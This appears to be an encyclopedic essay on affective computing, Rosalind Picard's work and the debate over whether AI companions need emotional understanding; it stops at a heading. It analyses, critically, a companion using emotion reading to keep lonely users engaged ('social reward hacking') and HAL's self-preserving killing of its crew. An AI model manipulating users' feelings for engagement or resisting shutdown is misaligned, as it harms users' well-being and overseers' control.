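# Affective computing and the claim that AI companions need emotional understanding to be useful and safe

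## What affective computing is, and what is claimed about AI companions

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can detect human emotion, respond to it, and display something like it. The name comes from *Affective Computing* (1995), a technical report by Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Psychologists use "affect" as a broad term for emotion and mood, including frustration and interest as well as anger and joy. For most of its history, the field dealt with cameras, microphones and skin sensors. Since large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) came into general use, it has also had to deal with AI companions, which people talk to for friendship, romance or comfort. Many of the field's supporters believe that a companion must understand what its user feels to help them without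 causing harm.

Picard defined affective computing as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". This is broad enough to include a program that finds the thrilling shots in a film or a speech synthesiser that sounds sad. In the retrospective *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE* (2010), Picard gave the definition with "deliberately" before "influences", which would exclude the irritation that a slow website causes. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) instead defines the subject by a list of abilities (recognising, processing, understanding, interpreting and simulating affect) and omits influence. That omission is awkward for companions, since much of the argument about them concerns what they do to people's feelings.

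### State, expression and experience

Picard distinguished emotional state, emotional experience and emotional expression, which people conflate in everyday speech. An emotional state is the condition a person is in while having an emotion. Emotional experience is what the person consciously perceives of that state. Emotional expression is what the person reveals of it, intentionally or not, through words, face, voice, posture or pulse. Other people and computers cannot observe the state directly and can only guess at it from the expression.

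A story from Picard's 2010 article shows how the three can differ. Jodie, a young autistic woman, learned that an event at which she was to speak would start half an hour late. She paced until a friend told her that it wasn't helping, then switched to the repetitive movements common in autism. Throughout, a wristband recorded her skin conductance, which rises with the activity of the nerves that prepare the body for action. Her skin conductance fell while she paced and rose after she stopped. Jodie had thought that pacing helped but wasn't certain, and her friend had misjudged it. This is one person on one evening, and skin conductance tracks only arousal. The highest peaks came during her talk, and the recording alone cannot separate fear from excitement.

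"Emotion recognition" is therefore a narrower term than it sounds. In 1995 Picard asked readers to take it as shorthand for measuring behaviour that corresponds, with high probability, to an underlying emotion. Her illustration was a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical tool for inferring something unseen from a series of observations. Suppose that at each moment a student is in one of three states: interest, distress or joy. The model contains a probability for every move between states (interest to joy is likelier than distress to joy) and a probability for every observable sign, such as an inflection of the voice, given each state. Write s for the state, v for the sign and t for the moment. The computer then looks for the sequence of states that makes the product of

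P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × P(vₜ | sₜ)

over all moments as large as possible. What comes out is a best guess, and it can only be as good as the probabilities that went in. People differ in how they show the same emotion, so Picard proposed fitting the model to one individual in known surroundings and giving up on a universal reader of emotions. In a recent interview with Christopher Watkin, host of the podcast *Silicon Spiritualities*, she put the limit more bluntly: the software attaches the label that a human observer would attach, and has no access to what the person feels inside.

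### Four kinds of computer

The 1995 report sorts computers by whether they can perceive affect and whether they can express it. With present-day examples, the table looks like this:

| | Cannot express affect | Can express affect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot perceive affect** | A spreadsheet | A synthetic voice that narrates an audiobook with feeling |
| **Can perceive affect** | A watch that estimates its wearer's stress | A voice assistant that picks up a user's tone and adjusts its own |

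According to Picard, most computers in 1995 were, like the spreadsheet, less sensitive to affect than a dog. But Picard (1999) accepted in *Affective Computing for HCI* that some machines are useful as rigid tools and may as well stay that way.

An audiobook voice sounds mournful at a funeral scene whether the listener is crying or asleep. This does no harm in a book, but a machine meant to help someone can be maddening when it doesn't respond to how that person feels. *Emotional Intelligence in Agents and Interactive Computers*, a set of slides by Picard (2005), describes an on-screen character that interrupts a busy user with useless advice and fails to detect the user's growing annoyance. When the user finally tells it to go away, it winks and does a little dance.

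Picard considered machines that perceive affect without expressing any promising, because they could adjust to their users, and so be better teachers or assistants, without alarming people who dislike the idea of emotional computers. The stress-tracking watch is designed to be this kind of machine, but Picard told Watkin that such devices are usually inaccurate about stress. Other machines are meant to both perceive and express affect. *We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands* (Pillay, 2026), published in TIME, reports that AI companies are investing in models that better detect emotion in a person's voice and respond to it appropriately. A chatbot that answers a sad message with sympathetic words also belongs in this category, though experiments would have to establish how much it perceives.

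Picard's table omits computers that induce emotions in their users, because all media already do so. She wrote that the open questions were how deliberately, how directly and for what purpose. She also left out machines whose own emotions drive their behavior. Her example was HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL talks about feelings and notices them in the crew. It then becomes afraid that the crew will disconnect it and kills all but one of them.

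Picard took the film as the statement of a real dilemma. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had studied patients with frontal-lobe damage who had an impaired ability to feel and struggled with decisions that other people make easily. If emotion helps people to decide, a machine without it may never become flexible or creative. But flexible and creative behaviour is also unpredictable, and a machine that put its own survival first could be deadly. Picard considered the ethics of such machines beyond the scope of her essay, which kept to recognising and expressing emotion. In a footnote, she doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings, and said that she used "having emotions" only descriptively, as when someone labels a computer's overload of conflicting information "frustration". She also wagered there that computers would someday be better than humans at feigning emotions. If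 programmers still gave machines internal emotional states, she wanted users to be able to see them, as this would have let HAL's crew notice its fear in time.

### From a rejected report to chatbots

Picard came to the subject reluctantly. She worked on computer vision and kept running into the problem of how a machine could tell what matters to a person. When she read about attention and memory in the brain, emotion kept coming up. She wrote out the case over a winter break and sent a later version to a journal, which rejected it. One reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. On the podcast ACM ByteCast, she recalled choosing "affective" to avoid the word "emotion", which she thought would ruin her career.

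In August 1995 Rosalind Picard renamed her research group at the MIT Media Lab "Affective Computing", and in 1997 she published a book with the same title. In it she argued that computers need to recognise and express emotion to be genuinely intelligent and to interact naturally with people, a thesis the lab quotes in *When AI Recognizes Emotion, with Rosalind Picard*. Workshops and European research funding followed, and by 2010 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, was publishing a journal on the subject.

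Picard co-founded two companies to commercialise the work. She started Affectiva with Rana el Kaliouby in 2009, building on research into tools for autistic people. Its revenue came mainly from advertisers, for whom it analysed viewers' faces on camera as they watched commercials, and it later moved into monitoring drivers. The Swedish firm Smart Eye bought it in 2021 for $73.5 million. Empatica, co-founded in 2013, makes medical wrist sensors that detect the bodily changes of a seizure and can alert someone nearby. Affectiva's software could use an ordinary webcam or phone camera, while Empatica's needed the company's own wearable sensors, but both were built specifically to read signals from the face or body.

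Language models broke with that. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, can discuss a bereavement or a quarrel fluently from typed words alone. Picard had already noted in 1995 that people perceive emotion in text, and in her terms a typed message is a form of expression like any other, but it was new for a general-purpose system to pick up the skill while learning to handle language. In *Affective computing has changed*, Schuller, Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues (2026) describe a "disruption" of the field by foundation models, which are large models with many uses. They used such models to generate and analyse emotional material in images, text and speech, and they warn that evaluating the models in this area raises its own problems. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) still keeps some of the old structure, dividing current research into "affective understanding" and "affective generation",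 which roughly match Picard's perceiving and expressing.

### What an AI companion is

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) distinguishes AI companions from other conversational AI by the social companionship they offer, as a friend, mentor, family member or lover. Replika, available since 2017, is a typical product. Users design an avatar, name it and choose what sort of relationship to have with it, and the app stores past conversations so that the relationship can continue from day to day.

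Many people also find companionship in general assistants, so marketing is a poor guide to what counts as an AI companion. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, uses "AI companionship" broadly to include seeking personal advice and emotional support from ordinary chatbots. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying software, and that a companion differs in having a relational purpose. The term "AI companion" is most useful if it covers any conversational system that somebody uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whatever its maker intended.

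Users seem to have driven most of the shift from assistant to companion. *A Life of Its Own* describes people experimenting, coming back, and sharing ideas for use and help with problems in online communities. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika and interviewed 30 people. In line with the products' branding, people mostly used ChatGPT for productivity and Replika for company, but some used Replika as a writing assistant and some confided in ChatGPT. Users of both systems liked the personal, emotionally resonant replies, and some qualities that no human friend has, such as constant availability and endless tolerance. Everyone in the survey had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, and many came from online groups for its users, so the study is better evidence that this crossover exists than of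 how common it is.

*Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that general-purpose chatbots are gaining popularity for companionship, in place of role-play platforms such as Replika and Character.AI. OpenAI learned how attached some of its users were when it withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025. Manoli and colleagues note that after widespread complaints, the company restored the model for a time and began making its successor "warmer and friendlier".

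### The usefulness claim and the safety claim

The view that AI companions "need emotional understanding" combines two claims, that they need it to be useful and that they need it to be safe. Emotional understanding here means inferring what a person probably feels and why, and predicting how a given reply will affect them, which is more than labeling the emotion in a face or a sentence.

The usefulness claim is that a companion or assistant serves people better if it has emotional understanding. The dancing character in Picard's slides is the standard example of an assistant failing for lack of it. A fair test would give some people a version that responds to their emotions and others an otherwise identical version that does not, then compare how much they learned, whether they finished the task, or how they felt a week later.

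The safety claim is that AI companions will harm people if they don't understand emotion, and that understanding it will reduce the harm. For example, if a user asks for a recipe and adds that nobody would notice if they were gone, a system that misses the remark will answer only the recipe request. Evidence on this claim is harder to collect because the worst harms are rare and may take months to show. It also has to cover harms that emotional understanding makes possible, since a system that can tell when a user is lonely can also tell when that user is easiest to keep talking. Picard told Pillay that she is "really troubled" by how companies now use the technology.

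Either claim could hold without the other. A companion that comforts someone every night might be useful by that person's own account but make it harder for them to turn to anyone else. A crude program that prints a crisis-line number whenever certain words appear might prevent some harm but be useless as company.

### Recognising, expressing and having emotion

Both claims are about what a machine can work out about its user. Recognising emotion is a separate ability from expressing it or having it, but people often argue for or against the claims with evidence about the other two, for instance that a chatbot sounds caring or that it cannot really feel. The audiobook voice expresses emotion but recognises none in its listener, and Jodie's wristband registered her arousal without expressing anything. Picard's *Affective Computing: Challenges* adds the example of Spock in *Star Trek*, who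 had emotions but was very good at suppressing their expression.

Simulated empathy, meaning words of care from a machine whether or not it feels anything, may require little of the other emotional abilities. Picard told Watkin about an early program from her group that encouraged people to exercise. A therapist who advised the group said she showed empathy by rephrasing what the person said and adding a word for the emotion. Picard was surprised that the method was so formulaic, and asked whether it worked on therapists too. It did, even when they recognised the formula. A program can use the same method. It needs some ability to recognise emotion to pick a fitting word, but it need not feel anything or understand why the person is upset.

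Researchers are still investigating whether language models have emotions in any sense. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic, and found internal representations of emotion concepts. These generalise across contexts, and artificially adjusting them changed the model's preferences and its rate of misaligned behaviour. They call these "functional emotions", without implying that the model experiences anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes a detail that matters more for companions than this label: the model maintains separate representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The latter is arguably evidence about emotion recognition, whether or not the model feels anything.

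*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to the label because emotions in biological systems reorganise processing by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and shifting motivation. On its reading of the Anthropic results, Claude's representations do none of this. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions part of the underlying evidence with a simple comparison. It takes stories about twelve emotions, written under instructions not to name the emotion, and represents each story by averaging fixed word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words regardless of context. This matched 41–51% of the stories to the right emotion, compared with 8.3% for a uniform guess. Decoding an emotion concept from a model's internals therefore does not by itself show that the model represents much more than the concept's dictionary meaning. The comparison used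 new stories because the originals are not public, and it does not address the experiments that changed Claude's behaviour, which remain the stronger evidence.

According to Pillay, Picard holds that engineers can build systems with emotional intelligence without first settling whether AI has emotions. The usefulness and safety claims don't depend on the answer either, since a companion might notice or miss a user's desperation whether or not it has feelings.

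## The arguments that companions must understand emotion, and the arguments against

Picard's early writings contain two arguments for giving computers emotional abilities, one about how machines make decisions and the other about how people behave towards machines. Both start from the importance of emotion to human beings, so they are easy to confuse, but only the second has much to do with AI companions.

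### Damasio's patients and machines that decide

The argument about decisions goes like this:

1. Patients whose brain damage leaves them less able to feel are also worse at making decisions.
2. So people need emotion to decide well.
3. So a machine that is to decide as flexibly as a person may need something like emotion too.

The evidence comes from Damasio's book *Descartes' Error* (1994). Campbell (1999) explains in a review that the error is treating emotion as a regrettable complication or as separate from the intellect. Picard attributed the patients' endless deliberation to the limits of logic, which permits an unlimited number of conclusions from any set of facts and doesn't show which are worth drawing. Something else has to end the search, and in Damasio's theory emotion does so by biasing the choice. A person looking for a restaurant could compare menus, prices and bus routes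 all evening, but a slight dislike of one place and a fond memory of another soon settle it. Picard thought that a robot governed only by rules, like the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, would get stuck much as the patients did.

The claim spread quickly. Daniel Goleman's *Emotional Intelligence* (1996) quoted Damasio with approval, Picard's book did the same a year later, and AI researchers began building models with a module called "emotion". Aaron Sloman, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, recounts this history in *Damasio's Error* (2009) to dispute the claim. The evidence from patients is weaker than it looks. An injury that impairs both feeling and deciding doesn't show that one depends on the other, because both might depend on the same damaged tissue. Similarly, a blown fuse can put out the kitchen light and stop the fridge, even though the fridge doesn't need the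 light to run.

The argument is even weaker when extended from people to machines, as Picard came to concede. In the late 1990s she wrote that emotion "appears to be a necessary component of intelligent, friendly computers like HAL", a line quoted in Times Higher Education's *A HAL of a way to take the chip off*. By 2003 critics had pointed out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and she agreed that intelligence might not require emotion. She said machines might have some equivalent of the wheel, which moves things from place to place but has no precise counterpart in any animal.

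A more modest engineering idea is still defensible. Picard's colleague Cynthia Breazeal was working on an expensive robot with 61 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and some movements would damage it. She wanted to give the robot internal warnings that would steer it away from harm, roughly as fear does for an animal. If such a warning counts as an emotion because it rules out bad options, then so does the part of a chess program that discards losing moves, and the claim that machines need "something like emotion" is true but trivial. If "emotion" means feeling, Damasio's patients provide no evidence that machines need it.

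Either way, the argument is about the machine's own decisions. A robot with excellent internal warnings could still fail to detect that a person in front of it is crying. The claims about usefulness and safety concern the user's emotions, so they need a different argument.

### Nass's experiments and the piano teacher

Picard's other argument starts from experiments by Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University:

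1. People apply to computers the social rules that they apply to one another.
2. Communicating emotion is a natural part of how people deal with one another.
3. So people will deal more naturally with computers that recognise and express emotion.

Nass and his colleagues reran classic experiments on how two people interact, replacing one person with a computer, and repeatedly got the same results. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the findings. People preferred computers that matched them in personality, that became more like them over time, and that flattered them.

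The list above is about more natural interaction, which doesn't necessarily leave people better off. Picard's main example is meant to show that emotional understanding is also useful. She imagined a computer that teaches the piano and can tell whether the pupil is interested, pleased or distressed. If the pupil is playing well and enjoying it, the computer offers harder exercises. If it detects frustration and many wrong notes, it slows down and encourages the pupil. If it detects distress but no wrong notes, the cause is less clear. The piece may be a moving requiem, or a key may be stuck, and the computer may need to ask. Picard drew on Barry Kort, a volunteer at Boston's Museum of Science, who described learning as a passage from curiosity through confusion and frustration to an "Aha!". Pupils usually get frustrated before they quit, so a teacher who notices in time can keep them going.

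This is a good argument for the piano teacher. It is less clear how far it extends to companions, for several reasons.

Nass's results are about people, and they hold however little the computer perceives. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by following preset rules. His secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. ELIZA could not recognise emotion in any serious sense. According to Kirk and colleagues, this research suggests that people respond socially to a technology only if it gives social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and appears to be a source of messages instead of a channel for other people's. British people, for example, spend almost five hours a day on their phones without forming relationships with the devices. A companion can meet both conditions without understanding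 its user.

The finding about flattery also complicates Picard's argument. If people respond to computers as they do to people, they will respond to charm and pressure from a computer as well as to tact. Kirk and colleagues add that most of this research, old and recent, used single sessions. It is better evidence of how people first respond to a machine than of how they fare after a year of using one.

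The piano pupil's wrong notes also help the teacher check its reading of the pupil's mood, and they let everyone else check whether the lessons work. When somebody talks to a companion about a lonely evening, their mood may be the only evidence available. Picard's teacher tries to maximise pleasure and interest and to minimise distress, which is harmless when the pupil must also learn the sonata. A companion with no other aim would be something that people enjoy and return to but may never benefit from.

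Picard never claimed that every machine needs emotional abilities, and in 1999 she acknowledged that some are fine as rigid tools. The case that these abilities are useful therefore has to be made separately for each product. She also noted that some people don't want a computer to sense their feelings, and that it would be "absurd" for the technology not to respect this. They might prefer an icon they can hit when annoyed. She also warned against machines that "twitch at every emotional expression". The exemption for rigid tools doesn't apply to companions, since people use them for friendship or comfort, but users may still want to choose what a companion detects.

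### Sloman's requirements

Someone who accepts that companions should understand emotion might still underestimate what it takes. Sloman made two versions of this point.

In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (2001), Sloman distinguished shallow definitions of emotion from deeper theories. The shallow definitions rely on what an observer can measure or a person can report, such as facial expressions, physiological changes or a desire to run away. The deeper theories connect emotional states to mechanisms in the mind's information processing that are hard to observe. For example, a system that correctly labels a widower's laugh may provide very little information about him. He may laugh at lunch, with a steady pulse, and still be grieving, in that thoughts of his wife keep interrupting whatever he tries to do.

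The later argument is about practical competence. Sloman's *Requirements for Artificial Companions* (2010) argues that a companion without arbitrary restrictions would need many of the abilities of a helpful domestic robot, even if it existed only on a screen. It would need to see, reason, plan and solve problems, because some of its intended users would want advice on manual tasks, which devices to buy and how to use them. If an elderly man were close to tears because he couldn't get the lid off his medicine, a companion that recognised his frustration and sympathised would help him, but less than one that explained how a child-proof cap works.

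Sloman wrote that these problems were beyond the state of the art, which was true in 2010 but is much less true now. A current chatbot can look at a photograph of the bottle and explain how the cap works. This weakens the argument as a prediction, but it still bears on the claim that companions need emotional understanding to be useful, because much of what looks like emotional understanding in a good helper is knowledge of the person's situation. Picard's office character annoyed people partly because it failed to notice their annoyance, but it would have annoyed them less in the first place if its advice had been useful.

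### The arguments from safety

The simplest safety argument is that a companion that doesn't understand emotion may miss signs of distress, such as a troubled remark in a request for a recipe. A harder case is a user who asks for help writing a goodbye letter to colleagues. The user may be changing jobs or planning suicide, and the right reply depends on which. A companion that always assumes a job change will sometimes help write a suicide note, but one that treats every such request as an emergency will offer a crisis line to people who are just changing jobs, and they will learn to ignore the offer.

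A reply that fits the person therefore requires some understanding of emotion, but the system also has to respond well to what it detects. Some protections, such as a limit on session length or a refusal to discuss methods of self-harm with anyone, work without any reading of the user's mood. The argument for emotional understanding is strongest where a blanket rule would be useless or intolerable, as with the letter.

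Kirk and colleagues describe a slower danger, which is that a long relationship with a companion can change both what the user wants and how the user judges the companion. This is a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what they ought to do. Developers usually specify what people want, then use people's feedback to check whether the system delivers it. The method depends on people's wants being stable and independent of the system. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for alignment that takes account of the mutual influence between user and companion.

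They name three dilemmas and tie them to competence, autonomy and relatedness, which one psychological theory treats as basic human needs. One request can raise all three. Suppose a woman asks her companion to write an apology to her sister. The companion could write it at once, as she wants, or help her learn to write it herself, which may serve her better later. If it has been advising her for months, it may be hard to tell whether the apology expresses her judgement or the companion's. And if she feels better after talking it over with it, she may never ring her sister.

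Kirk and colleagues are more persuasive about the problem than about what a companion must be able to do. They want "transparent oversight mechanisms for users' psychology" that catch harmful patterns before they develop. Such mechanisms would have to tell whether a user is gradually withdrawing from friends or just having a busy fortnight, which takes emotional understanding over months. But a separate monitor or the user's own review of past conversations could do this instead of the companion, and either might be more trustworthy than the companion's account of its own effects.

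Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) go much further in an article for *Science Robotics*. They argue that existing work on artificial empathy concentrates on its cognitive side (working out what someone feels) and its performance (saying the right thing). By leaving out affect, they say, this work promotes "sociopathic" behaviour. They draw a comparison with a person who reads others accurately but feels nothing at their pain, and so has no internal restraint against hurting them. They propose an AI with full empathy and an artificial form of vulnerability. Damasio is a co-author, and the article extends the argument about decisions to safety, claiming that the machine needs something like feeling to avoid harmful and irreversible choices.

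Requiring a companion to have feelings of its own demands far more than either claim about emotional understanding does, and the case for it is doubtful. A lack of feeling doesn't by itself make a machine antisocial, since spreadsheets have no feelings and aren't antisocial. Problems arise when a machine pursues a goal that conflicts with someone's interests, and developers may be able to restrain it by changing the goal or limiting its actions. Human empathy also restrains people unevenly, because they feel more for their own group than for strangers. And a machine that can come to harm may acquire a reason to protect itself, as HAL did. That conflicts with what AI safety researchers call corrigibility, meaning that people can modify a system or shut it down without resistance. Artificial vulnerability might make a robot gentler, but designers would have to show that it didn't also make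 the robot harder to switch off.

The disagreement is partly about the word "empathy", which covers several abilities. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that an AI's application determines which of them it needs. That seems right for companions, since handling the goodbye letter requires understanding emotion but not feeling it.

### Care that nobody stands behind

Other critics accept that machines may become very good at this but still object. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, published *Artificial Intimacy* in September 2026, after decades of studying how people relate to computers. *Who we become when we talk to machines* (Dizikes, 2026) retells one of her interviews. Brian, a middle-aged financial consultant, had recently broken up with a woman who called him emotionally unavailable. He asked his chatbot, which he had given a woman's name,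 whether his ex had a point. Turkle was struck that he asked this of an object with no emotions.

Turkle calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy", because a chatbot may tell a man that it loves him but doesn't care whether he then kills himself or cooks some pasta. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), she called the use of the first person "the original sin of chatbots", because there is no "I" there. Picard's group avoided this in an agent it built in the late 1990s to calm frustrated computer users. The agent had no face or voice, and Picard noted that it never used the pronoun "I".

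Turkle's charge combines a point about honesty with a prediction about behaviour. The point about honesty is strong where a product implies that someone is there. But developers can build a chatbot that responds quite differently to talk of suicide than to talk of pasta, whether or not it cares, and the safety claim depends on that difference. There is also a company behind the machine, and as Picard reminded Watkin, people sue that company when something goes wrong. Its interests may differ from the user's, which is a better reason for worry than the chatbot's lack of an "I".

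One prediction is that people will take a machine's empathy as the standard and turn away from friends who fall short of it. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* argues that asking another person for empathy is often an imposition, therapy is expensive, and friends tend to give advice when the asker only wanted sympathy. Because language models are always available and consistently compassionate, it predicts that people will stop asking one another for empathy and stop giving it. This is plausible, but so is the opposite. Picard told Watkin about a man in a terrible marriage who learned kinder ways of handling things from a conversational agent, tried them on his wife and stopped using the agent. Neither this anecdote nor Turkle's interviews can show which happens more often.

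Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that AI can supply the cognitive part of empathy but not the motivational part. In a talk reported by The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), she granted that AI can appraise emotions, discuss them and suggest what somebody may be feeling. But "empathy is hard work," she said, and people value the time and effort that a listener invests in them. Perry (2023) had argued in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* that a response that takes an AI no effort doesn't show that the recipient matters in any special way.

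Perry's *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) explains why the time and effort behind empathy should matter. Human empathy changes what the recipient expects about closeness and future commitment. A friend who gives up an evening to sit with someone after a funeral has shown that they will probably turn up next time. Comforting words from an AI companion that is talking to a million other people don't predict future support. Perry's experiments fit this idea. Participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply when they could have had a chatbot's at once, according to *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) from BFHU, a British charity that supports Perry's university.

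If Perry is right, better emotional understanding won't fix what is wrong with companions, because even one that understood its user perfectly would give up nothing to be there. The usefulness claim would then hold only for benefits that understanding can provide by itself, such as helping someone work out why they are angry. Those benefits may still be large. A self-help writer gives up nothing extra for each new reader, and some readers get a lot out of the book.

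### The reply in praise of empathic AI

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) defends artificial empathy. The four researchers who wrote it had long disagreed about the value of empathy, and one of them, Paul Bloom, is known for arguing against it as a moral guide. They set aside whether a machine can really empathise and focus on how its words affect the person who receives them. They argue that if people feel heard and cared for, that could be good for human welfare.

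They then compare AI with the empathy people actually get from one another. People avoid empathising with strangers, grow tired of it, favour their own ethnic or religious group, and will treat others unfairly to benefit someone they feel for. In their own trials, ChatGPT did none of these things. People are also more willing to confide in a machine, because they worry less about being judged. Human listeners are also scarcer than critics sometimes imply. Marc Brackett of the Yale Center for Emotional Intelligence told Pillay that, across 70 studies, only about 35% of people reported having had a non-judgemental, compassionate adult around when they were children.

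The evidence in the article was thin. The trials were informal conversations with one chatbot. In a study of medical questions from an internet forum, health professionals rated ChatGPT's bedside manner above that of doctors, but they were not the people who had asked the questions. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that researchers needed to find out what recipients think, and experimenters have since tried to.

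They also concede much of the critics' case. They accept that it is dishonest to deploy such a system without telling users what it is. They leave open Perry's point that recipients may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make the effort. People who get used to tireless sympathy may find human friends disappointing. People may also leave sympathising to AI and get worse at it, as drivers who rely on GPS may get worse at finding their way. A machine that validates everyone will also validate someone who wants to exploit a partner.

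The remaining argument supports expressions of empathy, which is a narrower claim than that companions need emotional understanding to be useful. If recipients benefit from the words, a program with a good formula and little understanding might do nearly as well as one that grasps their situation. The paper mentions the risk that empathic words may be inaccurate, and understanding would matter here. For example, "You must be heartbroken" is a poor thing to say to someone relieved by a divorce.

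The two sides have since moved closer together. Wenger, Cameron and Orlandi reject the idea that human or artificial empathy is inherently superior and ask what each offers a recipient in a given situation. In *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence*, Perry and Cameron (2026) describe both an "AI advantage" (people often rate machines as more empathic) and an "AI penalty" tied to learning that the source is a machine. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* likewise suggests asking which parts of empathy AI can reproduce rather than whether it can be empathic. It gives physical presence and shared vulnerability as examples of what remains human.

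### The dual-use objection

None of these trade-offs deals with the possibility that a companion will use what it understands against its user. Security specialists call a technology "dual-use" if the same capability serves both good and harmful ends, and emotion recognition is a clear case. Let s and v stand for the user's emotional state and the signs of it, as in Picard's model of the student, and let a be a possible reply. A system that makes full use of its information picks the reply with the highest value of

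E[U(a, s) | v]

This is the average of U over the states the user might be in, given the signs. U stands for whatever the developer has chosen to reward, which might be how the user feels next week or how many minutes they spend in the app. Either way, a better reading of s can raise the best achievable score and can't lower it.

Some invented numbers show how a companion could use emotional understanding to keep users talking longer. Suppose a user at midnight is equally likely to be lonely or bored. If the companion says "Don't go yet", a lonely user stays 40 minutes and a bored one leaves at once. If it tells a joke, a lonely user stays 10 minutes and a bored one stays 30. If the companion can't tell which mood the user is in, either line keeps the user for 20 minutes on average. If it can, it chooses the line that works better for each mood, and the average rises to 35. A system built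 to help the user could use the same understanding to say "Go to bed, and ring your brother tomorrow", but this one uses it to keep the user an average of 15 minutes longer each night.

Kirk and colleagues call the general form of this "social reward hacking", which they define as the use of social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. A companion might similarly unsettle a user, then get a high rating for comforting them. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because the unplanned effects of a long relationship are hard to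 identify.

Commercial pressure makes the objection a practical concern. Google DeepMind researchers quoted by Pillay wrote that developers choose how human an AI seems and have commercial reasons to make it seem more human, and that lonely people may be easier to manipulate. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned after the company announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. She warned that the company was creating strong incentives to override its own rules. Measuring how often companions manipulate their users requires audits and experiments.

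The objection shows that emotional understanding makes a companion better at pursuing its aim, whatever that is, so the safety claim fails unless it includes a condition on that aim. It doesn't show that a companion is safer if it can't read emotion. Flattery works on people in most moods, and a company can find out which parting messages keep users online by trying several on everyone and measuring how long they stay. A companion that can't read emotion but is built to hold attention may keep talking to a desperate person because it can't tell desperation from enthusiasm.

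In 1995 Picard proposed a partial safeguard called "affective symmetry", in which a computer that reads emotions shows the user what it has read. Users could correct its mistakes, and people who are often misunderstood could learn how they come across. A companion might display "You seem lonely tonight", for example. The user would then know what the system had inferred, but not what it was using the inference for.

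### Picard's change of tone

A student once asked Picard whether affective computing was better left unexplored. In her answer, printed in the 1995 report, she said she saw nothing wrong with computers that recognise or induce emotion, and that the worst result might be malicious manipulation. Film, music, marketing and politics already manipulated emotion for good and bad purposes, so she saw no reason not to use computers to understand it better. She considered recognising and inducing emotion "much less sinister" than a machine acting on emotions of its own.

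The comparison with film is too simple because a companion adapts to one person, in private, using what that person has told it over months. A film shows the same sad scene to everyone in the cinema, including someone who has just lost a parent.

By 2003 Picard was paying more attention to the danger. She told critics who saw any detection of emotion as unethical that nobody does wrong by noticing that a shouting boss is angry, or by trying to calm him with new information. But she agreed that machines could be used unscrupulously to mislead customers, invade privacy, or soothe emotions that were useful. The last of these is easy to miss because soothing looks kind, but a companion that correctly recognizes its user's discomfort may still be wrong to relieve it. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett made a related point to Pillay, saying that support that relieves distress is good, but a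 good therapist will also "hold your feet to the fire".

In February 2026 Picard, who founded affective computing, told Pillay, "I think we may have a crisis on our hands." She said AI companies were not using the technology in the spirit in which her group had developed it, "which was to help people flourish". With Watkin she discussed an imaginary 16-year-old who confides in a companion late at night and feels that it understands her better than most adults do. Picard called the companion perhaps the biggest red flag in the story. She said companies that must repay investors earn more the longer they keep people talking, and young users can get hooked to the point of neglecting real people. The machine may say "I love you", but it doesn't care if the user is then hurt. Turkle makes almost exactly the same complaint.

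Picard still sees value in emotional technology. She wears and tests medical sensors herself, and thinks a conversational agent can do good if it serves as scaffolding for a human relationship. Her view of who controls the machine, and what they want from it, has changed most. Her computer piano teacher served the pupil, and in her early papers she mostly assumed that other machines would serve their users too. She still believes that people respond to a machine's emotional behaviour much as they would to a person's. In 1995 this was her reason for building computers that recognise and express feeling. When she explained this belief to Watkin, she said that such machines push "our emotional buttons".

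## Reading emotion from faces, voices and bodies: what recognition studies show

To respond to a user's feelings, a machine must first guess reasonably well what they are. Before language models, engineers usually built systems for this by recording a face, a voice or a pulse and turning the recording into measurements called features, such as how far the corners of the mouth have risen or how fast someone is talking. People labelled the recordings with emotions, and a program called a classifier learned which features tend to accompany which labels so that it could label new recordings. Newer neural networks can find useful features in raw video or sound by themselves, but they generally still learn from labels that people supplied. Much of the dispute over emotion recognition is about what those labels mean.

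### Categories, scales and muscles

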